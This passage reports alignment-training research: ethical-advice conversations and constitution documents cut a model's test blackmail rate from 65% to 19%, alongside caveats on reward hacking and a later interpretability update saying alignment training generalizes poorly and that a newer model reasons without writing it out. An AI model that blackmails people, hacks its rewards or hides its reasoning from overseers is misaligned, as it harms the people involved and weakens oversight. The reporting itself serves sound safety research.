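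The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These conversations were quite different from the tests, but three million tokens (words or parts of words) of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

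These results suggest that teaching a model reasons works better than teaching it correct behaviour alone. They come from a limited set of tests, though, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in an environment that encourages it. A company that trains a model on both a constitution and program-computed rewards may be training it to behave in opposite ways.

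Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The effects of training are also becoming harder to determine, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore developing ways to inspect the network's internal activity directly.
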